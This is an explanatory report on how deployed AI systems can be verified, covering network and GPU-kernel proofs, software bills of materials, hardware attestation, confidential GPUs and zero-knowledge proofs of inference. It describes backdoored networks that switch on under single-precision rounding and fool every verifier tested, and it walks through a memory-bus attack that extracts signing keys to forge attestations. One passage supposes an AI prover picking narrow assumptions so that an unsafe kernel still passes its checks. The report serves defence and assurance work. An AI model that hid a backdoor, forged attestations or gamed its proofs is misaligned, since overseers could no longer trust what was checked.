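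They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. A property that forbade such changes would often be false, and better verification tools could not prove it in those cases.

There are too many possible prompts to list. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10^37 prompts of just eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that practical verification needs a set of inputs with a compact description, such as all strings that follow a certain grammar. This would suit a model that accepts only commands in a fixed format, but an assistant has to accept almost any text.

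The condition on the outputs is an even bigger problem. The rule for an ACAS Xu advisory compares five numbers, but whether a paragraph is dangerous depends on what it means, who reads it and what they already know, and people disagree about many cases. A developer could define "safe" as whatever a second network labels safe, but a proof would then show only that the second network labels the output safe, and that label could be wrong. Some useful conditions can be defined exactly, such as a requirement that every tool call come from an approved list. A short conventional program can enforce that rule by checking each call, and proving that program correct is much easier than proving the model correct.

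Proofs about the competition's sentence classifiers depend heavily on how language is translated into numbers. The classifiers recognise sentences such as a user asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers wrote variants of each sentence, used a language model to turn every variant into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the results. The tools then had to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. They found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes. However, a point in a box need not correspond to any real sentence, so some of these failures may never occur. A successful proof covers neither paraphrases that fall outside the box nor the language model that produces the numbers, which is by far the larger part of the system.

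### When the proof and the program do different arithmetic

Most network proofs treat weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give an example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In ordinary arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is 1. Single precision (32 bits) cannot represent 2^24 + 1, so the computer rounds it to 2^24 and gets 0. Double precision gives 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 is 1 in either format. GPUs split long sums among many threads, so the order can vary between machines and even between runs on the same machine.

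An attacker can use such a sum as a switch for a harmful part of a network, which turns on only when the sum is 0. A verification tool that uses exact real arithmetic calculates that the sum is always 1 and correctly proves that the ideal network is safe. But when the operator runs the network in single precision, the sum comes out as 0 and the harmful part is active on every input. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations and change their answers accordingly. Every verification tool they tested gave wrong results for these networks. Using more digits during verification does not help, because the deployed program still rounds. The proof has to cover the number format and every order of operations that the deployment allows.

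One alternative is to verify the network as an ordinary program, with its actual floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight general software verification tools on 912 such problems. In the basic configuration, CBMC gave the most correct answers, 371, but also gave 121 wrong ones. ESBMC made no mistakes but settled only 162 problems within the time and memory limits. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as another possible solution because its rounding errors have known bounds.

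### What is proved about the surrounding code

A proof about a network is of little use if the operating system lets another program overwrite the weights. The best-known verified operating-system kernel is seL4, which keeps programs on the same machine apart and controls how they communicate. Its central theorem is that its C code can do only what its specification permits. For the kernel, this comes close to meeting the third demand of a sensitive deployment, that the system do nothing else, because a hidden function in the C code would violate the theorem. On some processors, further proofs extend this to the compiled kernel, which also addresses Thompson's compiler attack. Other proofs show that a program cannot read or change memory without permission.

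These proofs assume that the hardware works as described and that a small amount of start-up and assembly code is correct. They also assume that any device able to access memory directly is either trustworthy or restrained by separate hardware, which matters for AI because GPUs are such devices. The proofs don't rule out leaks through timing. An operator could run an inference server in one of seL4's isolated compartments to keep its flaws from affecting the others, but the proofs don't cover the server, the GPU driver or the model's answers.

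Extending proofs to the whole stack by hand would take an enormous amount of work. *PROMISE* (2026) notes that CertiKOS, another verified operating system, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of kernel code. At that ratio, the 146,000 lines of vLLM would need about 4 million lines of proof, and the 36 million lines of the full stack about a billion. The 5,600-line monitor that Shi and colleagues put between the inference server and the GPU would need about 160,000 lines, slightly fewer than CertiKOS has, so a proof of the monitor alone is realistic.

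The usual theorem about a compiler is that the compiled program behaves only in ways that the source program allows. CompCert has a proof of this for most of C. There is no such proof for ptxas, the NVIDIA compiler that turns PTX, a readable low-level language, into GPU instructions. NVIDIA has not fully documented those instructions, so researchers generally prove properties of PTX or CUDA source code and trust everything below it.

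GPU kernels are short but difficult to verify, because thousands of threads run at once and share memory. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents Volta, which automatically checks whether two kernels compute the same thing. *ProofWright* (2025) uses language models to verify kernels that other language models wrote. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) compares kernels written by language models with the PyTorch code they are meant to implement. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) gives the most detailed account of GPU behaviour, using the proof assistant Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

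| Project | What it proves | Arithmetic | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driscoll and colleagues | Two GPU kernels give the same results, including for attention and matrix multiplication | Real numbers | The path through the code must not depend on the data |
| *ProofWright* | No memory errors or conflicting memory accesses in 74% of one set of AI-written GPU kernels | Real numbers or integers | Proves correct results only for some GPU kernels that treat each number separately |
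| Browne and colleagues | An AI-written GPU kernel matches its PyTorch original | 32-bit floating point | Supports a limited part of CUDA and trusts an outside solver |
| Koska and colleagues | A GPU kernel gives the specified result whenever it finishes | Real numbers | Hand-written code; trusts ptxas and the hardware |

A proof that treats a program's numbers as real numbers can miss errors caused by computer arithmetic. For real numbers, e^x / (1 + e^x) equals 1 / (1 + e^−x), so such a proof would accept either formula as a replacement for the other. But in 32-bit arithmetic, e^100 is too large to store, so the computer treats it as infinity. At x = 100, the first formula divides infinity by infinity and gives no valid number, while the second gives 1. Browne and colleagues found AI-written GPU kernels with faults that both conventional tests and real-number proofs would miss. Their own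 proofs treat functions such as e^x as unknown, so they hold however a machine computes those functions, provided that the PyTorch original and the GPU kernel use the same version of each.

Koska and colleagues verified nine small GPU programs, including a matrix multiplication for NVIDIA's Hopper chips and a simple version of FlashAttention, a widely used method for a central step in language models. The proofs have 34,034 lines for 454 program instructions, or about 75 lines per instruction. The Hopper program alone needed 17,000 lines for 98 instructions, because it copies data in the background while it multiplies. The researchers wrote the programs by hand to keep them simple, and production code is usually longer and more optimised. They also assume that a program never does anything that NVIDIA's rules leave undefined, and they do not prove that it finishes.

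None of these projects verifies a complete inference server. Even a fully verified server would run a model with a backdoor, because its specification requires it to apply whatever weights it loads. Showing that a particular machine ran the verified code is a separate task, which later sections cover.

### Proofs written by AI

Proof assistants let people use proofs from an AI system without trusting it, because they reject any proof with a wrong step. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Paraskevopoulou used Claude Code, an AI programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, to prove that one stage of the CertiCoq compiler preserves the meaning of programs. Human experts had spent several months on a proof for a closely related stage, and one of them had started the proof for this stage but set it aside as too complex. Claude Code produced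 about 7,800 lines in about 96 hours.

The AI had the earlier proof as a template, and people guided it and reviewed the results but wrote none of the proof. The main theorem covers only programs that finish. When the AI tried to extend the earlier method to programs that run forever, it found that the method fails for them and proved a counterexample.

*PROMISE*, from April 2026, reports that AI provers became much less effective on large developments in which many proofs depend on one another. Progress since then has been quick. *ProofCoder*, from November 2026, lets the AI agent edit the proof file and look back at earlier steps as it chooses. It raised the share of software theorems proved from 47% to 60% and roughly halved the computing needed compared with the previous best system. Koska and colleagues used several leading AI models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help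 with their model of GPU behaviour and their 34,034 lines of proof. Browne and colleagues ran 30 problems with each of two AI models on one workstation, which took about 14 hours for one model and 9 for the other. The AI models themselves did not run on the workstation and were used over the internet.

AI can also write the verification tools. Vibecheck, which finished second in the 2026 competition, was written with Claude Code in two months. It decided 3,108 checks in the main track, and none of its answers were counted as wrong. However, an operator has to trust Vibecheck's code for each positive answer, whereas a proof in Lean or Rocq, the proof assistant used for CertiCoq, needs only a correct checker and the right theorem.

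### Who checks the specification?

A proof assistant cannot check whether a theorem is the one the operator needs. In the terms of Daw and Holloway's Overarching Properties, it can help to establish correctness but not intent. People have to read the specification, which they can do only if it is much shorter than the proof. Koska and colleagues reviewed the 2,629 lines of definitions in their model of GPU behaviour, the programs, and the statements of what each program should compute. They didn't have to trust the AI's proofs, because Lean checked them.

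A theorem such as "every completed run gives the right answer" can also be true but useless, because it holds automatically if a mistake in the model prevents any run from completing. To rule this out, Koska and colleagues also proved that every permitted launch has at least one complete run. They checked that the proofs contained no placeholders for missing steps and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

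Browne and colleagues use the PyTorch program as the specification, which leaves less for people to write. A fixed translator turns the program into Lean, so the AI cannot change what it has to prove. But if the PyTorch program contains a mistake, a correct GPU kernel will reproduce it. The AI also chooses some of the assumptions for the separate proof of memory safety. It is instructed to choose the weakest reasonable ones, but nothing enforces this. An AI could, for example, prove that a GPU kernel is safe for lists whose length is a multiple of 32. The proof would pass every check, but the kernel might still write outside its memory when a user sends 33 items. A reviewer can catch this by comparing the assumptions with the inputs that the inference server sends. This comparison requires information about the deployment that the proof assistant does not have.

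## How can a user check which code and model are running?

A user can have the machine's hardware sign a record of the software it started, then compare that record with approved values. This works well against remote attackers and dishonest administrators, but someone who can open the machine can forge the record with equipment that costs less than $1,000. Even a genuine match only identifies the code and weights, without showing that they are safe. Before approving a version, someone has to know what is in it.

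### Listing the parts

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, the components inside those, and so on. Operators mainly use it to check for known vulnerabilities. When someone finds a flaw in an image library, for example, an operator can search the list to see whether the stack includes that library.

The current general guidance is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published with 17 partner agencies in July 2026. Under this guidance, suppliers should list every component at every depth, give a hash for each executable component, and mark any information they lack or are withholding. The guidance covers AI software but allows suppliers to leave out files that are not code, so a supplier could follow it fully without mentioning the model's weights.

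For the parts specific to AI, CISA points to *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. It adds seven groups of information, covering the bill of materials itself, the system as a whole, the models, the datasets, the infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators. For each model, the supplier should list the producer, the version, any earlier model it derives from, and a hash of the weights or the model file. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular open model, an operator can use the record of earlier models to find which of its own models derive from it.

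The G7 guidance is voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 agencies acknowledge that an SBOM is "not sufficient" by itself and recommend connecting it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

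An SBOM is still only the supplier's account. A digital signature on it shows who wrote it and that nobody has changed it since, but Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that fully verifying a list's accuracy goes beyond the new minimum. If a developer omits the model it fine-tuned, the recipient cannot tell from the list. The recipient can check the hashes more easily, by computing the hash of each delivered file and comparing it with the one listed.

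Gloria Z (2026) warns in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that two models with very different properties could share a hash if the procedure for hashing their weights does not fix the order of the numbers, or if the check happens too early in the loading process. For example, if an operator hashes the full-precision file and the server then quantizes it, the hash identifies the file on disk but not the quantized model that answers users.

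### From source code to an installed file

Suppose a supplier publishes the source code of an inference server and delivers a compiled copy. Several kinds of evidence can help the customer check whether the copy was built from that source, but each leaves some uncertainty.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on code or weights | Who signed the file, and that it has not changed since | Whether the signer's build machine or training data had been tampered with |
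| Build provenance | Which source and build service produced the file | Whether the build service was honest and secure |
| Reproducible build | That the published source gives exactly this file | Whether the source or the build tools are malicious |
| Transparency log | That everyone sees the same list of published versions | Whether anyone has inspected them |

Build provenance is a record of how a program was compiled, signed by the service that compiled it. A supplier can have GitHub Actions, an automated build service, compile the code and sign the record. The SLSA framework sets out how to secure such builds. The customer then has to trust the build service instead of the supplier's own build machine.

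A reproducible build removes that need too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the procedure for programs that will run in a trusted execution environment (TEE). One party builds the program and publishes the result, and the others rebuild it from the same source and compare. The build usually has three stages: compiling the code, putting it into a container, and packaging the container for the TEE. Each stage must produce identical files for every party, and a single timestamp can make them differ. If the build is not reproducible, reviewers can use tools that analyse the compiled program and compare it with the source, but this is less conclusive.

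This check won't detect Thompson's compiler attack if everyone uses the same tampered compiler, because they will all produce the same tampered file. Attackers may also be able to tamper with the tools on their way to the builder. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that software for building TEE programs had been downloading its tools over an unencrypted connection.

Model weights have no practical equivalent of a reproducible build. Retraining a large model would cost about as much as the original run, and rounding differences on the GPUs would probably produce different weights anyway. For most models, the earliest evidence is therefore a signed file, and the customer has to trust the supplier's account of how it was made.

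A valid signature also does not stop a supplier from making a special version for one customer. Transparency logs address this problem. A log is a public list that its operator can add to but cannot change without detection, and independent witnesses sign it so that the operator cannot show different people different lists. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose fraudulent website certificates. Unmitigated Risk describes how Sigstore, a service for signing software, publishes every signature in a similar log called Rekor. Customers can refuse any program that is not there. A supplier could still log a malicious version, but it could not deny having done so. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that the log does not guarantee that anyone has looked at it.

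### How hardware records what it starts

The evidence so far concerns files. To find out what a particular machine is running, a user needs attestation, which works as follows:

1. A small program built into the chip computes a hash of the firmware, adds it to a record in protected hardware, and then starts the firmware.
2. The firmware does the same for the next program, which does the same for the operating system, and so on up to the inference server. Each component enters the record before it starts, so a malicious one cannot keep itself out.
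3. The user's software, called the verifier, sends a random number. The hardware signs the record and the number with a private key, and returns them with a certificate from the chip's maker.
4. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the number, which shows that the reply is fresh. It then compares the record with the approved values.
5. If everything matches, a key server releases the key that decrypts the weights. It encrypts this key so that only the attested machine can open it.

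The record has a fixed length however many components it covers, because the hardware updates it by the rule

new record = hash(old record, hash of the new component).

A toy example shows the effect. Suppose each component's hash is a three-digit number, the record starts at 0, and each new record is the last three digits of 37 × (old record) + (component's hash). The table compares an approved start-up with one in which somebody has changed only the bootloader file, so its hash is 906 instead of 905.

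| Component | Approved number | Record | Number after the change | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| Bootloader | 905 | 149 | 906 | 150 |
| Operating-system kernel | 127 | 640 | 127 | 677 |
| Inference server | 650 | 330 | 650 | 699 |

The final record is 699 instead of 330, even though the last two components are the approved ones. In the toy version, an attacker could hide the change by also loading an inference server with the number 281, which brings the record back to 330. Real systems use cryptographic hashes such as SHA-384, and nobody knows a feasible way to find a file that would restore the approved record.

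The check protects the weights because the key server, in the last step, releases the key only to a machine that passes. Trusted Computing Group notes that a verifier has no effect on security if it only logs its results where nobody looks. The key server is therefore an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit its list of approved values can give the weights to a different machine. An attacker who gets into an administrator's cloud account may be able to do this with one small change.

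Operators also have to remove a release's value from the approved list when someone finds a flaw in that release. If an operator left an old vLLM release on the list after a patch, an attacker could start that release, pass attestation, receive the key and then exploit the known flaw.

### What the record can miss

An attacker may not need to change any file that the record covers. Gloria Z. reports that security reviewers at Trail of Bits identified incomplete measurement as a major source of vulnerabilities in their audit of a private AI service for WhatsApp. A program's startup settings can matter as much as its code. For example, turning on an option that saves every prompt does not change an inference server's file, so the file's hash stays the same. Tinfoil, a company that sells private inference, includes a configuration file in the measurement, and a small program that runs first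 enforces the settings in that file.

The record describes what the machine loaded, so it may miss changes an attacker makes to a program after it has started. A record that covered only the software would have been the same before and after the model-file attack on vLLM by Shi and colleagues. Including the model file would have helped only if somebody had noticed the problem before approving the file.

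Attestation is also limited to one environment. Gloria Z notes that a hypervisor can start a second virtual machine beside the attested one, with a different model and no monitoring. This isn't a problem for a user who only wants to know where their own prompt went, because they can encrypt it so that only the attested virtual machine can read it. A regulator who wants to know everything the hardware is doing would need other evidence.

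Even a complete, fresh and genuine record may identify a model with a backdoor. Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only when backed by something real, such as an audit. Since nobody can audit everything, it suggests that a supplier pay for one thorough audit that all its customers can rely on.

### Joining the processor and the GPU

Early TEEs protected a single small program on the CPU. Newer ones such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine by encrypting its memory with keys that the hypervisor cannot read. But the GPU is a separate device with its own memory.

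NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing, has a mode that extends this protection to the GPU. The protected virtual machine and the GPU first set up an encrypted connection. The GPU blocks access to its memory from outside the virtual machine and switches off debugging features. It also has its own key and produces its own attestation, which covers its firmware. The verifier has to check both attestations and confirm that both devices belong to the same machine.

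Accelerators without such a mode can still be attached to a CPU's TEE, for instance by giving the protected virtual machine sole access to the device. Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that this is not fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted.

Protection slows large models surprisingly little. Biderman, Narayan and Ré measured the slowdown in *Mind the Trust Gap*, using an H100 joined to an AMD processor. The GPU computes as fast as usual, and the delay comes from encrypting everything that passes between it and the processor. Averaged over batch sizes, this reduced requests per second by 22% for a model with 3 billion parameters but by only 0.3% for one with 32 billion, because a larger model spends more of its time computing. Attestation added 2 to 6 seconds at the start of each chat. The demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure with closed-source virtual machine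 code, so its users still had to trust Azure, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge.

These measurements used a single GPU. The largest models do not fit into one TEE, which Gloria Z lists among the unsolved practical problems. Each connection between GPUs also needs protection.

### Private inference at Apple, at Anthropic and in the open

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which serves the AI features on its phones and computers, is the best-known system that combines attestation with a transparency log. Apple publishes every production version of the server software in the log, and a user's device sends requests only to servers whose attested measurements appear there. Apple has also released a virtual version of the environment for researchers to examine. Requests travel through a relay run by another company, so an attacker who breaks into one server does not learn whose requests that server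 is handling.

But Apple also makes the chips and issues the certificates that authenticate them. *OpenPcc* (2026) criticises this arrangement because a user who does not trust Apple cannot check with an independent party. Only part of the source code is public, so outsiders can inspect the published software but cannot rebuild it.

Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, is a design guide and does not describe a running service. The design protects the user's data from everyone else and the model weights from the cloud provider. The program inside the TEE is a generic loader that contains no secrets, so the model's owner, the cloud provider and the users can all read its code. The encrypted weights arrive separately, and the loader can decrypt them only after attestation. The paper also recommends starting from an empty container and adding only the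 libraries the program needs, to reduce the attack surface. Small operating systems built for TEEs serve the same purpose.

*OpenPcc* presents an open-source system with similar aims that runs on hardware anyone can buy. Intel and NVIDIA, which don't run the service, vouch for the chips. An attacker might show the user a genuine attestation from one machine and then send the prompt to another. To prevent this, each server creates an encryption key pair when it starts, and its signed attestation includes a hash of the public key. The user's software encrypts the prompt with that public key, so another machine cannot read it. The server has no remote login and erases the prompt before the response leaves.

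The researchers tested it with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on vLLM, using one server with a fifth-generation Intel Xeon processor and one H100. They tried 16 combinations of prompt length and batch size and compared the results with the same service running unprotected. The median delay before the first token rose by 6.7%, and by 28.9% in the worst case, a single short prompt. Tokens then arrived 3.8% more slowly at the median. A full attestation took about two seconds, but the user's software can reuse the result for several minutes. The user's software ran on the same physical server as the model, so these figures exclude ordinary network delays.

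The prototype's security analysis assumes that the user's software checks measurements of the firmware, the operating-system kernel and the application. But the firmware measurement is the only software measurement that the prototype's description lists as checked. If the kernel and application measurements go unchecked, a provider could replace the inference server without changing the value that the user sees. The prototype also accepts machines whose protective firmware is out of date. Gloria Z recommends treating such machines as insecure as soon as a patch exists.

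### Attaching a test result to a model

Attestation can also show that a particular model got a particular score on a test. Normally a developer has to trust an auditor with the weights, or the auditor has to trust the developer with the test questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) describes a way to avoid both. After each checks a TEE's attestation, the developer sends the TEE the encrypted model and the auditor sends it the encrypted test. The TEE runs the test and signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and this statement goes into a public log. When a user later talks to the model in another TEE, each answer can come with a signed statement that links it to the tested model and its score.

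Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's form of TEE, which did not let them use a GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using a 4-bit quantized version on the CPUs and the 16-bit version on the GPU.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE, four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
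| Ordinary CPU, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary CPU, eight cores (same hourly price as the TEE) | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| Ordinary GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The audit in the TEE cost 2.2 times as much as the same work on an ordinary four-core CPU and, at the prices in the paper's table, about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the ratio to a GPU as 21.7, but that figure is for the ordinary CPU. Most of the extra cost comes from the lack of a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on a protected GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference.

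The protocol also lets a developer test a quantized copy and then deploy the full model, with a signed statement that the copy was made from that model. This is a weak point, because the score applies only to the quantized copy, and here the two versions differed by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU. The score is also only as informative as the benchmark. Schnabl and colleagues add proof that nobody swapped the model or misreported the score.

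### Forging an attestation for less than $1,000

Everything above depends on the hardware keeping its signing key secret. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues published an attack that extracts the key from up-to-date Intel servers (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They built a device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard and records the traffic. They used second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas an earlier attack of this type had been estimated to need $170,000 of equipment.

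The traffic is encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always look the same when encrypted. Intel's older TEEs for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and the server version had to handle a terabyte. The attack uses the repetition to read a secret:

1. The attacker changes the operating system so that the memory of interest lies on the tapped module, and so that the protected program runs in small, controlled steps.
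2. To sign an attestation, the program first writes a table of values in a known order. The attacker records what each entry looks like when encrypted.
3. The program then works through a secret number piece by piece, and for each piece reads the matching entry. The attacker recognises the encrypted entry and so learns that piece.
4. One signature gives the attacker enough to work out the signing key. They can then sign any attestation they like, for any software, on a machine with no protection at all.

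Chuang and colleagues also bypassed NVIDIA's protection without compromising the GPU itself. They passed off a genuine attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran AI workloads with no TEE. This worked because the check that ties the GPU to the right machine relies on the CPU's attestation, which they could forge. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. The *OpenPcc* prototype ran on the same generation of Intel processor that the attack broke.

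The chip makers do not plan to fix this. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such physical attacks remain outside what its TEEs are meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that an update could not change how existing chips encrypt memory. Intel advises users to check how well the machines they rely on are physically protected, and notes that a machine's owner can identify it during attestation. Some services have since begun to accept attestations only from specific processors in buildings known to be secure. This is sensible, but users must again trust the people who guard the building.

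Other attacks do not require opening the machine. Some use side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as its timing, its use of shared caches or its pattern of memory accesses. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights from patterns in encrypted memory. It also lists a flaw that Google found in 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their own low-level code, which could let an attacker load a malicious update. Vendors can patch many such flaws, but some come from features that make processors fast, and removing those features would slow the processors. *OpenPcc* leaves side channels out of scope.

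### Whose computer is it?

Ryan Hurst, who writes Unmitigated Risk, thinks the industry has oversold TEEs. He starts from a rule Microsoft published in 2000, which says that a computer is no longer yours if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to it. A cloud provider has that access to its own servers, so Hurst rejects the claim that a cloud TEE stops the provider from seeing a customer's data. He accepts narrower claims, for example that a program with a given measurement signed a given document.

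His own example is a service that issues digital certificates from AWS Nitro Enclaves. It produces a new attestation for each certificate and includes the certificate's hash in it, which is much more specific than a single attestation at start-up. The long-term signing keys stay in a separate tamper-resistant device from a different manufacturer, so an attacker who breaks the TEE does not get them. The certificates expire after seven days, which limits the damage if an attacker obtains one.

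Hurst is right about the owner of the machine, but narrowing the claim helps less than his distinction suggests, because an owner who has extracted the signing key can forge a statement about a single certificate as easily as one about a whole server. Hurst concedes that his design would not stop someone inside AWS with full physical access and unlimited effort. It does defend against hacked software, rogue administrators without that access, and tampered builds. Those threats are more common, and a TEE gives real protection to customers who mainly fear them.

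The value of attestation therefore depends mostly on who has physical access to the machine. An agency that runs a model on servers it owns and guards is in the best position. It can use attestation to catch a tampered update or an administrator who loads the wrong weights, and its guards should keep out anyone who would physically tamper with the hardware. A cloud customer has to rely on the provider's guards as well as on the chip.

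A treaty inspector is in the worst position, because the host owns the machine and has years to tamper with it. The host government may also have influence over the chip maker. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can use a vendor's certification key can produce a valid attestation for a chip that does not exist. An inspector who suspects this needs evidence that does not depend on the chip's signature.

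## Can a result be checked without trusting the machine that produced it?

A user can check a model's answer without trusting the machine that produced it, either by getting a cryptographic proof of the computation or by repeating it on a machine they trust. Proofs became practical for very large models only in 2026, and producing one still takes roughly 50 to 90 times as much GPU time as producing the answer. Repeating the computation takes far less GPU time, but the checker needs the model's weights, and two untampered machines often give slightly different answers. Neither method relies on a signing key inside a chip, so extracting such a key does not help an attacker defeat either check.

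### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and it is much cheaper to check a product than to compute it. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a simple test in the 1970s. Suppose a prover, the party that makes a claim about a computation, multiplies

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

and reports the product C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]]. The last entry should be 50. The verifier, the party that checks the claim, picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr.

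| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Half of the vectors expose this error, and at least half expose an error in any wrong product, whatever its size. If an entry in some column is wrong, switching that column's entry in r between 0 and 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so they can be equal for at most one of the two choices. Twenty independent tests therefore miss an error with probability at most 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the twenty tests take about 1.5% as many multiplications as the product itself.

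The prover has to commit to C before learning r, because a prover who knew that r would be (1, 0) could put anything in the second column of C and still pass the check.

Freivalds' check is not enough to verify a whole model's computation. The verifier needs both of the matrices being multiplied, so it must have the weights, and the check doesn't cover the other arithmetic a model does between multiplications.

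### Proving every step

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. Here the statement is that a particular set of weights turns a given prompt into a given answer, and the secrets are the weights. The systems differ in their cryptography, but they broadly work as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, typically a single hash that depends on all of them. It cannot change a weight later without the hash failing to match.
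2. It converts the model to whole-number arithmetic in a finite field, where numbers wrap around at some prime p. If p is 7, for example, 3 × 5 equals 1, because 15 leaves a remainder of 1.
3. It replaces functions such as exponentials with lookup tables, and proves that every value it used is in the table.
4. It runs the model, commits to the intermediate values, and proves that each step follows from the one before.
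5. It computes the random challenges by hashing its own commitments, so it cannot pick convenient ones. Anyone can then check the proof later without contacting the provider.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) makes a separate proof for each layer. Each proof includes commitments to the layer's input and output, and the verifier checks that one layer's output is the next layer's input. Several machines can therefore generate proofs for different layers at once.

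Two of the systems below, zkLLM and Sable, rely on a method called sumcheck, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding it up. For example, a prover might claim that the four values of g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy, with x and y each equal to 0 or 1, add up to 9. The prover first sends the sum over y = 0 and y = 1, which is 7x + 1. The verifier checks that the values of 7x + 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9. It then picks a random x, say 5, where 7x + 1 is 36. The prover sends g(5, y) = 16y + 10, and the verifier checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to 36. The verifier then picks a random y, say 4, where 16y + 10 is 74, and confirms that g(5, 4) is also 74.

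A prover who starts with a false total has to send a false formula to match it. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so the verifier's random choice almost always exposes the lie if there are enough numbers to choose from. With 30 variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the verifier needs only 30 rounds. The method suits neural networks well because they rely on matrix products, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum. In a real system, the prover supplies the last value from the committed data and proves that it matches the commitment.

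If a sum can exceed the prime, the wrap-around in step 2 could let a prover replace the right answer with a wrong one that leaves the same remainder. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion because small numbers make proofs fast, but some sums inside a model come close to that size. Sable therefore limits every quantity so that none can wrap.

### Proof systems from 2024 to 2026

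Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM showed in 2024 that such proofs could handle a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve in November 2026, the same month that Sable appeared. The table gives only results that the developers measured.

| System | What it proved | Proving time | Proof size | Hides the weights? | Effect on the model's output |
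|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2 13B, 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on an A100 GPU | 183 kB (for the 7B version) | Yes | Perplexity changes by under 0.5% |
| NanoZK | One small transformer block | 94 seconds on a CPU | 5.7 kB | Yes | Perplexity changes by under 0.01% |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters), 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 223 seconds on an H100 GPU | 18.8 MB per request | Yes | Top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 7% to 9% of positions |
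| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on an RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 141 MB | No | Top token differs at 14% of positions; perplexity rises by 8.3% |

Solberg calculates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though part of the gain comes from a faster GPU. FlashProve is about as fast as Sable if one counts only the roughly 17 billion parameters its model uses for each token. Progress on large models was even faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the Llama 4 model that FlashProve processes at about 110 tokens a second.

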